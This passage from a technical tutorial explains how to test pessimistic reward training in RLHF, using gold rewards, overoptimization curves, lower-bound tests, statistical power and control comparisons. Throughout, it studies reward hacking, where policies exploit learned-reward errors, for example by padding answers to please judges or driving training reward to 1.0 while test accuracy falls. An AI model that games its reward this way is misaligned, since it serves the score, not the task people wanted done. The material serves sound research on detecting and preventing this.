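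The tester then trains a fresh adversary against this mixture, adds its reward to the table, and solves again. When both players keep adding best responses, this is the double oracle method from game theory. In the example, one new reward changes the mixture to 93 percent a and 7 percent c, with a true worst case of 0.43. The run's last iterate never settled and its uniform average was poor, but its checkpoints already included both responses used in the solution. If the best mixture's worst case stays well below the best guarantee achievable by further training, the saved policies are missing a useful response, and the tester also has to train new policies against the mixture of adversarial rewards.

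## Measuring the policy with a held-out gold reward

The checks so far test whether training reached the pessimistic solution. A policy can pass all of them and still write poor responses, for instance because the true reward lies outside the reward set. Detecting this requires a gold reward, a measure of quality not used in training.

### Four kinds of gold reward

| Measure | Independence it needs | Main weakness |
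|---|---|---|
| Large reward model that labelled synthetic comparisons | Training uses its labels but never its scores | Stands in for people, and may differ from them |
| Known scoring rule | The same rule must lie behind the preference labels | Few tasks have one |
| Separate judge model | No part in labelling, reward training or tuning | May share the reward model's biases |
| Fresh human comparisons | New prompts, and annotators who don't know which model wrote what | Cost, and disagreement between annotators |

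In a synthetic experiment, the reward model that labelled the training data defines the truth, so a fall in its score is a real loss, even though that model may look like the least independent choice. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that training a small reward model to imitate a much larger one simulates how a large reward model imitates people. The tester can also compute the gold model's preference loss on the training comparisons to see whether the true reward lies in the reward set, which is impossible with human labels.

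A scoring rule is useful here only if it judges text by the same standard as the preference labels. In PET's movie-review task, one language model both labelled the comparisons and scored the final text for positive sentiment, so the match is exact. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) trains its reward models on general chat preferences but measures true reward by checking for exact answers to school mathematics problems. A gap between learned and true reward could mean that the policy exploited errors in the learned reward, or that the labels rewarded something other than correct arithmetic.

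When the labels came from people, the held-out gold reward is usually a judge model. Xu and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to compare PET's summaries with human ones, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4. If the judge and the reward model both score long answers higher, a policy can raise both scores by padding, so a second judge from another model family is worth adding.

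Fresh human comparisons avoid that problem but are noisy. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) notes how much annotators and rating procedures vary, and uses repeated ratings to predict how human-rated quality changes as a proxy is optimized. If annotators reverse a tenth of their choices at random, a true win rate of 60 percent becomes 58 percent, and detecting the preference takes about 1.6 times as many comparisons. People may also prefer a response that only appears to do what they wanted, and new annotators could easily make the same mistake.

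### When a measure stops being held out

A gold reward stays held out only while nobody uses it to make decisions about the run. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest gold score favors checkpoints that got lucky on the evaluation prompts and checkpoints that exploit the gold model's errors. Rescoring the chosen checkpoint on new prompts removes the effect of luck, but revealing the exploited errors requires a different judge.

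The luck in picking the best-scoring checkpoint can be substantial. *What Broke & Why* (2026) picked checkpoints of a search agent using about 36 questions per dataset. The best checkpoint scored 66.7 percent on one dataset but 55.6 percent on a 500-sample test, and nearby checkpoints changed rank. With 36 questions the standard error is about 8 points, so a drop of 11 isn't surprising. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) found that gains measured on the selection set were 1.8 to 10.8 points too high on average, depending on the size of the set.

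Larger tests reduce the bias without removing it. In *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), reporting each benchmark's best checkpoint instead of one at a fixed training budget raised the baselines' scores by 1.98 points and those of the paper's own methods by 1.71. Several differences of less than a point changed sign depending on how the checkpoint was chosen.

*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures the inflation by splitting the test items in half, choosing a checkpoint on one half, and scoring that checkpoint on both. The inflation is the apparent gain on the selection half minus the gain on the other half.

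A gold reward also stops being held out once it is used for tuning. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, never update a policy on their gold model's scores. But they use a stronger reward model of this kind to set the adversary's budget and tune other settings, and they report each method's peak gold reward. This may favor methods with more settings to tune.

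### The 2022 set-up and current practice

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* introduced the synthetic design because reliable curves would have required too many human labels. A 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses in place of human annotators. The researchers trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90 percent of those labels and kept the rest as a test set. They then optimized policies against the proxies, usually without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold reward.

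With reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at log d = α/β − 1 and falls slowly at first. The policy has lost only 8 percent of its peak gain at twice the peak's KL divergence, 39 percent at four times, and all of it at about 7.4 times. A run that stops soon after the peak can therefore look as if it resists overoptimization.

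The 2022 gold model always labeled the higher-scoring response as preferred, even when the two scores were nearly equal. A reward model can keep improving its fit to such labels by widening its reward gaps, so the reward set may exclude the gold reward at its original scale. A test of pessimism should avoid this by sampling each label with its Bradley–Terry probability under the gold reward.

Recent studies use the same design with different models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses Skywork-8B as the gold model for two of its four policies and GPT-4.1 Nano for the other two. Every 50 steps, it also measures how often the proxy and gold models agree on which of two responses from the current policy is better. A drop in agreement is a good early warning, because the proxy's accuracy on the original comparisons can stay high while its accuracy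 on new responses falls.

Wang and colleagues train a half-billion-parameter policy on a proxy that agrees with the gold model on 85.7 percent of pairs. They average each reward over five seeds, shift it to start at zero, and plot it against KL divergence.

### Reading the curves

The basic plot shows the gold reward, the adversarial reward and the maximum-likelihood reward, each as an advantage over the baseline policy. The adversarial reward needs two curves, one that scores each checkpoint with the reward model saved alongside it and one that scores every checkpoint with the final reward model. Without the second curve, the tester can't tell whether a change in the adversarial reward came from the policy or from the adversary.

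Plotting gold reward against training step shows when something changed, and plotting it against KL divergence shows how far the policy had moved. A policy that cycles between checkpoints may pass the same KL value several times, so averaging by KL can hide the cycle.

| Gold reward | Learned rewards | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Both rise | The policy is improving, or the run is too short to show a fall |
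| Peaks, then falls | Both rise | The adversary is missing errors, or the true reward is outside the reward set |
| Peaks, then falls | Maximum-likelihood rises, adversarial falls | The adversary has found the errors, but the policy hasn't responded |
| Flat | Both flat | The policy has barely moved, perhaps because of excessive pessimism |
| Flat | Maximum-likelihood rises | The policy is gaining on features that the gold reward ignores, or the gold reward has reached its ceiling |
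| Oscillates | Oscillate, often out of step | Cycling, or noise if the pattern disappears on new samples |

Ordinary training gives clear examples of a learned reward rising while the gold reward falls. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trains models on graded checklists and tests them on a different benchmark. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent near step 240 and averaged 28.2 percent over steps 400 to 600, while the proxy climbed to 72 percent. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

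Two checkpoints aren't enough to show how gold reward changes over training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a policy's rating by its own reward model rose from 1,808 to 1,971 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 502. The policy led a comparison policy by 163 points at step 450 and trailed it by 41 at step 460. The paper describes the result as divergence from a reference model and doesn't conclude that people would have seen a decline.

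An inaccurate learned reward does not always produce a peak either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding a constant to the true reward makes every score wrong but leaves the ranking intact, so selecting the highest-scoring response does no harm. Whether a peak appears depends on whether the errors favor the responses that training makes more common.

#### Comparing trends

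In *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions*, Xu, Suresh and colleagues (2024) used the comparison of curves as a diagnostic. Their nine datasets came from simulated robot movement, where the simulator supplies the true reward. For each dataset, they sampled a million pairs of 20-step clips and drew the preference labels at random from Bradley–Terry probabilities. They then trained a reward model, optimized policies on it, and plotted the policies' performance under the learned and true rewards during training. If the two trends diverge, they consider the method not pessimistic enough.

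The paper's own method, PRC, allows only actions close to those in the data. In the examples shown, its two trends agree. Training with a KL penalty or no protection sometimes produced opposite trends. Summed over the nine datasets, PRC scored 669.6, compared with 530.2 for the KL penalty and 521.3 for no protection. These scores come from each method's best policy during training, which was chosen partly by its true reward. The paper doesn't report how often the trends agreed.

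The diagnostic tests the whole recipe rather than the reward model alone. PRC's reward model is trained by ordinary maximum likelihood, and all of PRC's pessimism comes from the limit on actions. Trends in the learned and gold rewards can also agree because the policy hardly changed. For an adversarial run, the final reward model should score every checkpoint, since a successful adversary may lower the rewards it assigns while true quality rises.

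#### Repeated rounds of RLHF

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the 2022 design for four rounds, collecting new labels on the latest policy's responses each time. A 7-billion-parameter gold model provided the labels, and the proxies had 70 or 160 million parameters. Most configurations had eight seeds. Each round had 6,000 training steps, and they scored the policy on 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 steps.

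In the first round, gold reward fell below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, gold reward stayed positive even at high divergence for the methods that restarted from the original policy. Combining the labels from all rounds worked best, but some overoptimization remained, and most methods gained little after the third round. A policy that continued from an overoptimized one often failed to recover.

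They also found that the full distributions of proxy and gold scores moved apart again at high KL, even in later rounds when the average scores were close. A plot of averages can therefore miss errors among the highest-scoring responses, which have the most influence on training. The gap between proxy and gold shrank over four rounds of fresh labels without an adversary, so a small gap alone isn't evidence of pessimism.

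### The lower-bound test

A pessimistic reward should not overstate the policy's quality. The direct test is whether the final policy's advantage over the baseline is no larger under the adversarial reward than under the gold reward:

A(π, r_adv) ≤ A(π, r_gold)

In the hard-limit game, this follows if the gold reward is in the reward set and the adversary has found its best response, since the adversary could have chosen the gold reward itself. The weighted game allows a small excess. The adversary's total payoff includes λ · L(r), so the same argument gives

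A(π, r_adv) − A(π, r_gold) ≤ λ · [L(r_gold) − L(r_adv)]

Suppose the true rewards in the three-response example are 0.85 for a, 0 for b and −1.21 for c. The 95/5 mixture has an adversarial advantage of 0.43 and a gold advantage of 0.74, so it passes. A policy that always answers c, trained on the frozen saddle-point reward, also has an adversarial advantage of 0.43, but its gold advantage is −1.21, so it fails by 1.64.

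With synthetic labels, the tester can measure both sides of the weighted inequality. If the excess is larger than the right-hand side allows, either the adversary did not find its best response or its reward class can't represent the gold reward.

#### Putting the rewards on one scale

Subtracting the baseline's reward removes differences in the zero point, but the learned and gold rewards may still have different units. The Bradley–Terry formula fixes the unit of a learned reward, but a gold model may rate responses from 1 to 10. The tester can multiply the gold scores by a constant k, chosen so that σ(k · gold gap) best predicts the labels on held-out comparisons. If typical gaps are around 1 after rescaling, 5,000 comparisons determine k to within about 4 percent.

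The adversarial reward should keep the scale it had in training. The 2022 study rescaled its proxies to fit held-out labels, and Wolf and colleagues gave every reward model a mean of zero and a variance of one. Both choices suited their purposes, but here they could erase the effect being tested. If an adversary had halved every reward, standardizing the scores would undo the change.

If the gold measure is a win rate, the tester can average σ(r_adv(y) − r_adv(y′)) over the same pairs of policy and baseline responses and compare this predicted win rate with the judge's. The test is only approximate, because win rates give little weight to rare but very bad responses. A policy that raises the reward of nine responses in ten by 0.5 and lowers the reward of the tenth by 10 would win 56 percent of comparisons, while its average reward would fall by 0.55.

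#### Passing because of excessive pessimism

Any reward model that scores the policy low enough passes this test. A policy that copies the baseline also passes, because its gold and adversarial advantages are both zero. Xu and colleagues wanted PET's reward to be a tight lower bound, so the size of the gap between the two advantages matters as well as its sign. With a 2-nat allowance, the adversarial advantage should be about two standard errors below the maximum-likelihood one. If the gold advantage is many standard errors above the adversarial one, this suggests that the adversary lowered the policy's score too much.

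In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, training on the worst-case value reached a peak gold reward of 0.79, compared with 1.20 for PPO without that protection. Their alternative, which minimizes the worst-case shortfall from the best policy under the same reward, reached 1.43. These results are good evidence that worst-case training can be too pessimistic. But their adversary may change any response's reward by the same amount, regardless of how well the preference data cover that response, and training against an adversary that has to fit the comparisons might work better.

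Comparing the trained policy with a second policy helps measure how much reward the trained policy gives up. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that when an algorithm maximizes a lower bound, its guarantee depends only on how far that bound underestimates the best policy. If the run passes the lower-bound test and its policy is a best response to the adversarial reward, that policy can fall short of any other policy by at most the amount the adversarial reward underestimates the other policy. In the example, the adversarial reward underestimates the policy that always answers *a* by 0.42, and the trained policy falls short of it by 0.11. The tester can make the same comparison with an early checkpoint or a well-tuned ordinary run.

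The gold model may also score responses too high. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that models that grade reasoning steps consistently overestimated the chance of success, especially on harder problems and on responses from weaker models. A gold model with the same fault would make the lower-bound test too easy to pass.

### Splitting the results by coverage

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the penalty is largest where the preference data are thin, so pessimism should help most there. On prompts that the data cover well, a pessimistic policy and an ordinary one should earn similar gold rewards.

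The tester needs a coverage score for each response. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, and treats a large prediction error as a sign that a response is unusual. This needs no labels, but the error may also be low for a familiar style that the comparisons never tested. The last-layer uncertainty calculation described earlier, which uses a matrix built from differences between compared responses, is closer to the coverage the theory uses.

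The two policies write different responses, so grouping each policy's responses by coverage separately would compare different prompts. It is better to group the prompts by the coverage of the ordinary policy's responses and compare both policies within each group. Suppose a fifth of the prompts resemble the three-response example, where the ordinary policy always answers c, and the policies tie on the rest. The pessimistic policy would then lead by 1.95 in that fifth and by 0.39 overall. An equal lead in every group would suggest a general improvement in training.

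### How many prompts and seeds

For a win rate p measured on n independent prompts, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With a win rate of 40 percent and 1,000 prompts, this is about 1.5 percentage points. If two methods with win rates near 40 percent are tested on separate sets of 1,000 prompts, the difference between them has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a lead of under one point could easily be due to chance.

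Using the same prompts for both methods helps. If the methods get different verdicts on only 20 percent of prompts, the standard error falls to 1.4 points. Power calculations of the kind *evalci* automates give the number of prompts needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference:

| True difference | Separate prompts, for each method | Shared prompts, 20% different verdicts |
|---|---|---|
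| 1 point | 37,700 | 15,700 |
| 3 points | 4,200 | 1,700 |
| 5 points | 1,500 | 630 |

Splitting 1,000 prompts into four coverage groups makes the standard error in each group twice that of the full set, so the per-group comparison needs more prompts than the overall one.

Sampling several responses per prompt can also reduce noise, but they don't count as separate prompts. Published error bars may be too narrow for reasons like this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small. At that rate, a reported standard error of 1.5 points could actually be 2.5 to 3.75 points.

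Every single-run win rate against human summaries in the PET paper is a multiple of 0.2 points, which suggests 500 test prompts and a standard error of about 2.2 points. PET's lead over PPO with a KL penalty, 40.8 to 40.2 percent, would then come from three prompts and could be due to the choice of prompts. Its lead of more than 33 points over PPO with neither a KL penalty nor a pessimistic reward is far too large for that explanation.

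A win rate against one fixed opponent doesn't reliably rank methods against each other, so direct comparisons were more informative. The judge preferred PET's summaries to those of KL-penalized PPO 57.2 percent of the time, more than three standard errors above an even split if the test again used 500 prompts. PET won only 50.1 percent of the time against DPO, even though DPO had a lower win rate against human summaries than KL-penalized PPO.

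Evaluating on more prompts can't correct for an unusual training run. Xu and colleagues repeated their main comparisons with a second seed. On movie reviews, PET scored 98.3 in the first run and averaged 96.1 over both, so the second run scored about 93.9, below DPO's average of 95.0. With two seeds, a 95 percent confidence interval extends 12.7 standard errors on either side of the mean, compared with 2.8 for five seeds and 2.4 for eight.

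If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two methods with five seeds each is uncertain by about ±2.2 points, even with unlimited prompts. Comparing the methods seed by seed, with both starting from the same initial policy and preference data for each seed, can reduce this uncertainty if those shared choices cause much of the variation.

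## Other reasons a run may resist overoptimization

A steady gold reward shows that a run resisted overoptimization, but not that pessimism was the reason. Incidental regularization is anything else in the run that helped prevent overoptimization. Adversarial runs have many sources of it, because adding an adversary can also shrink the rewards, slow the policy down, add an imitation loss or train the reward model further.

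### Smaller rewards

An adversary can lower the policy's advantage by halving every reward. With a KL penalty, the best policy depends on the rewards only through r/τ, so halving them has the same effect as doubling τ.

In the three-response example, with a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, training on the maximum-likelihood reward gives response c a probability of 92 percent. Halving the rewards lowers this to 77 percent. If the gold rewards are 0.85 for a, 0 for b and −1.21 for c, the policy's average gold reward rises from −1.05 to −0.75. Doubling τ would have had the same effect without an adversary.

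The tester can easily spot rescaling by plotting the adversarial reward against the maximum-likelihood reward for the same responses, with both rewards measured from the baseline. Pure rescaling puts the points on a straight line with a slope below 1. The saddle-point reward can't produce that pattern, because it gives a and c the same score.

This explanation cannot apply to some training algorithms. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to a prompt and computes each one's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Halving every reward therefore changes nothing, with or without a KL penalty. The division can also undo useful flatness in the reward by magnifying small differences. If half the responses in a group score 0.43 and half score 0.44, GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and +1, just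 as it would if they had scored 0 and 10.

### Flatter rewards

Policy-gradient training raises the probability of responses that score above the policy's average. If the likely responses all score about the same, the policy barely changes. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure the spread in scores with reward variance, the variance of the reward over the policy's own responses. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to one over the cube root of the initial variance. The bound holds for both the learned reward and the true reward.

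A pessimistic adversary tends to flatten rewards because it lowers the highest ones most. For a uniform policy in the example, the maximum-likelihood reward has a variance of 0.22 and the saddle-point reward has a variance of 0.04, so the theorem's minimum time is about 75 percent longer with the saddle-point reward. Once the policy stops answering b, the saddle-point reward is the same for all the remaining answers. If that reward were frozen, a policy split evenly between a and c would not change, and its gold reward would stay at −0.18.

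Razin and colleagues tested the theory by training a 2.8-billion-parameter model, using a strong reward model to simulate human judgment. One of their rewards ranked every pair of responses correctly, but with only small differences in score. Its variance was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for five ordinary reward models, and training with it raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models. Across these six reward models, variance correlated with the first epoch's gain in both the training reward (0.98) and the true reward (0.83). They had put all the rewards on a common scale first, so differences in scale don't explain the result.

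A flat reward can therefore postpone overoptimization beyond the end of a run. If the policy is only moving more slowly, the curve of gold reward against training steps should be a stretched version of the ordinary one, while the curve against KL divergence should be roughly unchanged. A higher gold reward at the same divergence suggests that the learned reward improved. Razin and colleagues found that more accurate reward models typically reached a given true reward at a lower divergence.

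### Short runs and small steps

A short run can look pessimistic even when it trains on a badly overestimated reward. For example, the earlier reference policy writes a 60 percent of the time, b 35 percent and c 5 percent. If it trains on the maximum-likelihood reward with exact policy gradients, a learning rate of 0.1, a separate logit for each response, and no KL penalty or adversary, then after 500 steps it writes a about 96 percent of the time and c less than 3 percent, which is close to the pessimistic solution. But this reward is highest for c, which overtakes a after roughly 2,000 steps.

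Each response's gradient is proportional to its probability, so common responses with good rewards gain probability first, while rare responses with overestimated rewards take much longer to become common. Reducing the learning rate to 0.01 would make the same process take about 20,000 steps.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the length of a run can matter. They trained a 1-billion-parameter summarization model with DPO and with their own method, χPO, which penalizes leaving the reference policy more strongly. GPT-4o judged the summaries against those of a fixed baseline, and the table gives average win rates over three seeds.

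| Regularization coefficient | Epochs | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

With the usual setting of 0.05 and one epoch, the difference between DPO and χPO is well within the noise, and a tester who stopped there would have concluded that they were equally robust. At that setting, DPO's win rate peaked after about half an epoch, so early stopping would have hidden the whole decline.

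If the gold reward is still rising at the last checkpoint, the tester should keep training until the gold reward clearly falls in an ordinary run with the same settings. If it never falls in the ordinary run, the comparison provides little evidence about the adversary.

### How the adversary becomes an imitation loss

Liu and colleagues avoid training a separate reward model by turning the adversary into an extra loss on the policy. Their method, regularized preference optimization (RPO), starts from the KL-penalized game described earlier, in min-max order. For a fixed reward, the policy's best penalized score is τ · log Z, where Z is the partition function E_ref[exp(r(y)/τ)]. Substituting it removes the policy from the problem and leaves

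τ · log Z − E_base[r] + λ · L(r)

The next step writes the reward in terms of π_r, the policy that is optimal for it:

r(y) = τ · log(π_r(y)/π_ref(y)) + τ · log Z

Averaging this over the baseline's responses and substituting it for E_base[r] cancels τ · log Z. The preference loss depends only on differences between rewards, so log Z disappears there too. Apart from a constant, the objective becomes

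−τ · E_base[log π_r(y)] + λ · L(τ · log(π_r/π_ref))

The first term is a supervised fine-tuning loss, which makes the baseline's responses more likely, and the second is the DPO loss. The supervised loss takes the place of an adversary that favors the baseline's responses over the policy's, and it trains the policy directly to imitate the baseline.

#### Worst-case reasoning or plain imitation?

The example shows that the imitation term can do much more than make the policy imitate the baseline. Suppose the baseline always answers b, the reference policy is uniform, τ = 0.1 and λ = 0.108. Without the term, the policy answers c 92 percent of the time and a 8 percent. Adding it produces the KL-penalized solution given earlier, which answers a 92 percent of the time. Only b appears in the term, yet nearly all the probability taken from c goes to a. This is because the term pushes down both a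 and c relative to b, but a hundred comparisons counteract this for a and only four do for c.

Liu and colleagues used the dataset's preferred responses as the baseline in their experiments, which makes the two explanations much harder to separate. In the example, a wins 70 comparisons, b wins 31 and c wins 3. A policy that copied these winners would answer c only 3 percent of the time, because c is rare in the data. It would rarely answer c even if c's few comparisons had been enough to establish its quality.

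The paper's illustration has the same ambiguity. It has three responses and one comparison, in which a beats b. DPO drives the probability of b to zero but doesn't determine how to divide the rest between a and c, so a policy that gives the bad response c half the time is still optimal. Adding log π(a) to the objective makes the policy always answer a. Either pessimism or imitation could explain avoiding c, since c was never tested and so never won a comparison.

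The main training evidence has this problem too. DPO often makes the preferred responses less likely during training, which Liu and colleagues attribute to overoptimization. RPO reduces this decline, but its imitation loss directly raises the probability of those responses, so the decline would shrink even if pessimism played no part. However, Huang and colleagues show in a small example that DPO can lower the probability of every response in the dataset, while χPO, which has no imitation loss, raises the probability of the main one. A smaller decline can therefore be an effect of pessimism.

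The chosen weight supports the simpler explanation. Liu and colleagues set η to 0.005, which corresponds to a data-fit weight of 200 on the average loss. The three-response example needs a weight of 11.2. At 200, the adversary in that example could lower the reward of the 95/5 mixture by only about 0.02. Real data may be much less informative than the example, which would make the adversary stronger, but a weight this large gives little reason to expect strong pessimism. An imitation loss can still matter at a small weight because DPO's gradient shrinks once it has separated a pair of responses, while the imitation gradient continues.

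The benefits in practice are mixed. RPO won 56 percent of comparisons with DPO in one model series and 54 percent in another. Each result comes from 150 examples, so the standard error is about 4 points. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) compared DPO with and without the supervised loss in four settings, using 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. On a chat benchmark that corrects for response length, the supervised loss lowered the score by 0.2 to 3.4 points in three settings and raised it by 1.8 in the fourth.

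#### The criticism from Huang and colleagues

Huang and colleagues argue that DPO with this supervised loss does not reliably prevent overoptimization. In their counterexample, the reference policy produces a safe response half the time and each of two rare responses with probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. The safe response has a reward of ½, one rare response has a reward of 1, and the other has a reward of 0. The reward class contains just two models, which differ in which rare response they give the reward of 1.

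With a probability of at least 6 percent, neither rare response appears in the data, so both reward models fit equally well. The imitation term doesn't break the tie, because the reference policy, which is also the baseline here, produces the two rare responses equally often. If training selects the wrong model and τ is small, the trained policy puts too much probability on the worthless response. In the full version of the proof, the policy falls short of the safe response by at least 1/16, regardless of the weight on the imitation term. A larger τ reduces the guaranteed shortfall, but only in proportion to 1/log n.

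The proof depends on a gap between max-min and min-max. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Liu and colleagues' theorem rules out this gap for convex reward classes. Adding the average of the two models to the counterexample's class would remove the failure. That average gives both rare responses a reward of ½, so the min-max solution would use it, and the policy would gain nothing by favoring a rare response over the safe one.

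Rashidinejad and Tian raise another objection, to a closely related failure result for DPO in the same paper. They point out that the policy has to change its probabilities for responses without receiving any samples of them, which they say makes the conclusion fail for gradient-based training. This objection is fair if every response has its own adjustable probability, but weaker for a neural network, where training on one response also changes the probabilities of others.

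The criticism shows that the imitation loss doesn't guarantee pessimism in general, but it doesn't show that the loss usually fails. A large network may be close enough to the convex case for the theory to be useful. A tester would need to show that the loss penalizes poorly tested responses more than well-tested ones, since it could raise the probability of preferred responses with or without pessimism.

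### Closeness to the reference policy

Staying close to the reference policy can work as a crude form of pessimism. Buckman and colleagues describe methods that penalize distance from the data-collecting policy as a trivial special case of methods that penalize uncertainty. The penalty is safe but imprecise because it ignores data coverage. Such methods stay close to imitation and may miss the best policy even with unlimited data.

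KL divergence is a particularly loose measure of this risk. If a policy raises a response's probability from one in a thousand under the reference policy to one half, its KL divergence is about 2.8 nats. If the response started at one in a million, the divergence is about 6.2 nats, only about twice as much, although a dataset drawn from the reference policy would contain a thousandth as many examples of it.

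Huang and colleagues replace this measure with the chi-squared divergence D, which is half the average squared difference between π(y)/π_ref(y) and 1 over the reference policy's responses. They prove that a reward model's average error on the policy's responses is at most about √(1 + D) times its typical error on the data. In the first case above, D is about 125 and the multiplier is 11. In the second, D is about 125,000 and the multiplier is 354, so the penalty grows with the possible error.

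χPO applies this idea by changing one function in the DPO loss. Where DPO uses log(π/π_ref), χPO uses π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref). If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the coefficient is 0.05, a KL penalty allows the best policy to make a response up to about e²⁰, or 485 million, times as likely as before. The combined penalty allows a factor of only about 21, up to a constant. With the coefficient tuned to a target policy, the resulting policy is provably nearly as good as that target if the reference policy covers it well.

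This is strong evidence that penalizing distance from the reference policy can provide the protection against overoptimization expected from pessimism, without an adversary. The mechanism is less clear from the experiments. At the same coefficient, χPO's policy also stayed much closer to the reference policy in KL divergence, which may explain part of its advantage.

#### Hacking without moving far

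Rashidinejad and Tian prove that staying close to the initial policy isn't always enough to prevent overoptimization. In the example for their Proposition 1, the initial policy chooses equally among three responses, and the data cover the best response well and a bad response poorly. At least about 10 percent of the time, the bad response looks good by chance, and DPO then falls more than 0.15 short of the best available policy on a reward scale from 0 to 1. The result holds for any KL coefficient. It also covers the related methods IPO and SimPO, and χPO with a coefficient of up to ⅓.

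The policies in this example can't move far from the uniform starting policy, because every logit must lie between 0 and 1. With three responses, this limit keeps the KL divergence below about 0.13 nats. A tester who took low divergence as proof of safety would miss the failure.

But the result concerns how these methods use the penalty, and it doesn't show that every distance penalty fails. If the bad response appears once and wins, the loss on that pair keeps falling as the gap between the two responses grows. In DPO, the KL coefficient changes the scale of the gap without removing the incentive to widen it, so the bound on the logits largely determines how wide the gap gets. A sufficiently heavy explicit penalty on a bounded reward would avoid the error by holding the policy at its starting point, but then the policy wouldn't learn anything.

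Proposition 1 is also compatible with the guarantee for χPO. Rashidinejad and Tian explain that Huang and colleagues assume the comparisons come from the reference policy. Under that assumption, responses the reference policy often produces are also compared often in the data. This no longer holds when developers reuse a dataset from other models, which is common.

Their own method, POWER, replaces the KL penalty with weighted entropy, which rewards policies for spreading their probability, and adds an adversarial reward. As in RPO, the adversary turns into a supervised loss on preferred responses. POWER finds the best available policy in the first example if the weight η exceeds (2 + e)/(N − (2 + e)), which is about 0.05 for 100 comparisons. It fails in a second example, as do DPO, χPO and DPO with the supervised loss. There, the initial policy already favors a good response that the data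 cover poorly and that looks bad by chance. Worst-case reasoning doesn't help because it lowers the estimated value of poorly covered responses even further.

#### Does closeness count as pessimism?

Buckman and colleagues reasonably describe penalizing distance from the reference policy as pessimism, since a policy that stays near well-tested behavior has a better worst case than one that doesn't. But the penalty keeps the policy near what the reference policy usually does, which can be a poor guide to what the annotators tested.

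The diagnosis depends on whether the protection responds to new evidence. Suppose annotators compare c with b 400 times instead of 4, and c still wins three quarters of the comparisons. Its maximum-likelihood reward stays at 1.10, but with a 2-nat allowance its lowest plausible reward rises from −1.21 to 0.87. The pessimistic policy now always answers c. With a fixed KL penalty of τ = 1 and a reference policy that seldom writes c, the trained policy still answers c only 8 percent of the time, because neither the reward nor the penalty has changed. Developers can reduce τ as they collect more data, but this weakens the penalty on every response, including untested ones.

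### Refreshing the reward model

A reward model that keeps learning can also resist exploitation without becoming pessimistic. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to solve mathematics problems using a reward model that sees the correct answer. They compared a frozen reward model with one updated at each training step.

With the frozen reward model, accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 58 percent to below 52 around step 120. The training reward jumped to nearly 1.0 at the same time, a clear sign of reward hacking. With the updated reward model, the training reward stayed around 0.5 and test accuracy kept improving.

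Final scores were also higher when the reward model was updated. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 58.0 percent over five benchmarks with Cooper, 57.5 percent with a rule-based answer checker as its reward, and 54.9 percent before training. The paper reports an average of 38.9 percent with the frozen reward model, but the five scores it lists average 29.2 percent. A Llama model showed the same pattern, with 42.7 percent for Cooper and 24.8 percent for the frozen reward model.

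For each problem, Cooper uses a rule-based checker to pick out a correct response from the current policy. An assistant model then alters that response so that it ends in a wrong answer, and the checker confirms the error. The update raises the correct response's score relative to the altered one's. Because the update doesn't search for the lowest plausible reward, Cooper is closer to the accuracy games described earlier than to a pessimistic game.

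The updates also add new information, because the checker labels fresh responses throughout the run, whereas a pessimistic adversary is limited to the original comparisons. Cooper's success is therefore good evidence for refreshing a reward model with reliable labels, but not for worst-case rewards. Reward scale can't explain the result either, because Hong and colleagues train the policy with GRPO.

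A lower training reward can reflect accuracy rather than pessimism. If the reward falls from 1.0 to 0.5 and half the policy's answers are correct, 0.5 is accurate. The tester can check this by scoring correct and incorrect responses separately. A refreshed reward model should lower the scores of incorrect responses and leave those of correct ones high, while a pessimistic model should also lower the scores of correct responses of a kind that its data barely cover.

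## Control experiments that isolate pessimism

Control experiments separate pessimism from incidental regularization by changing the features of a run separately.

### Crossing the reward with the KL penalty

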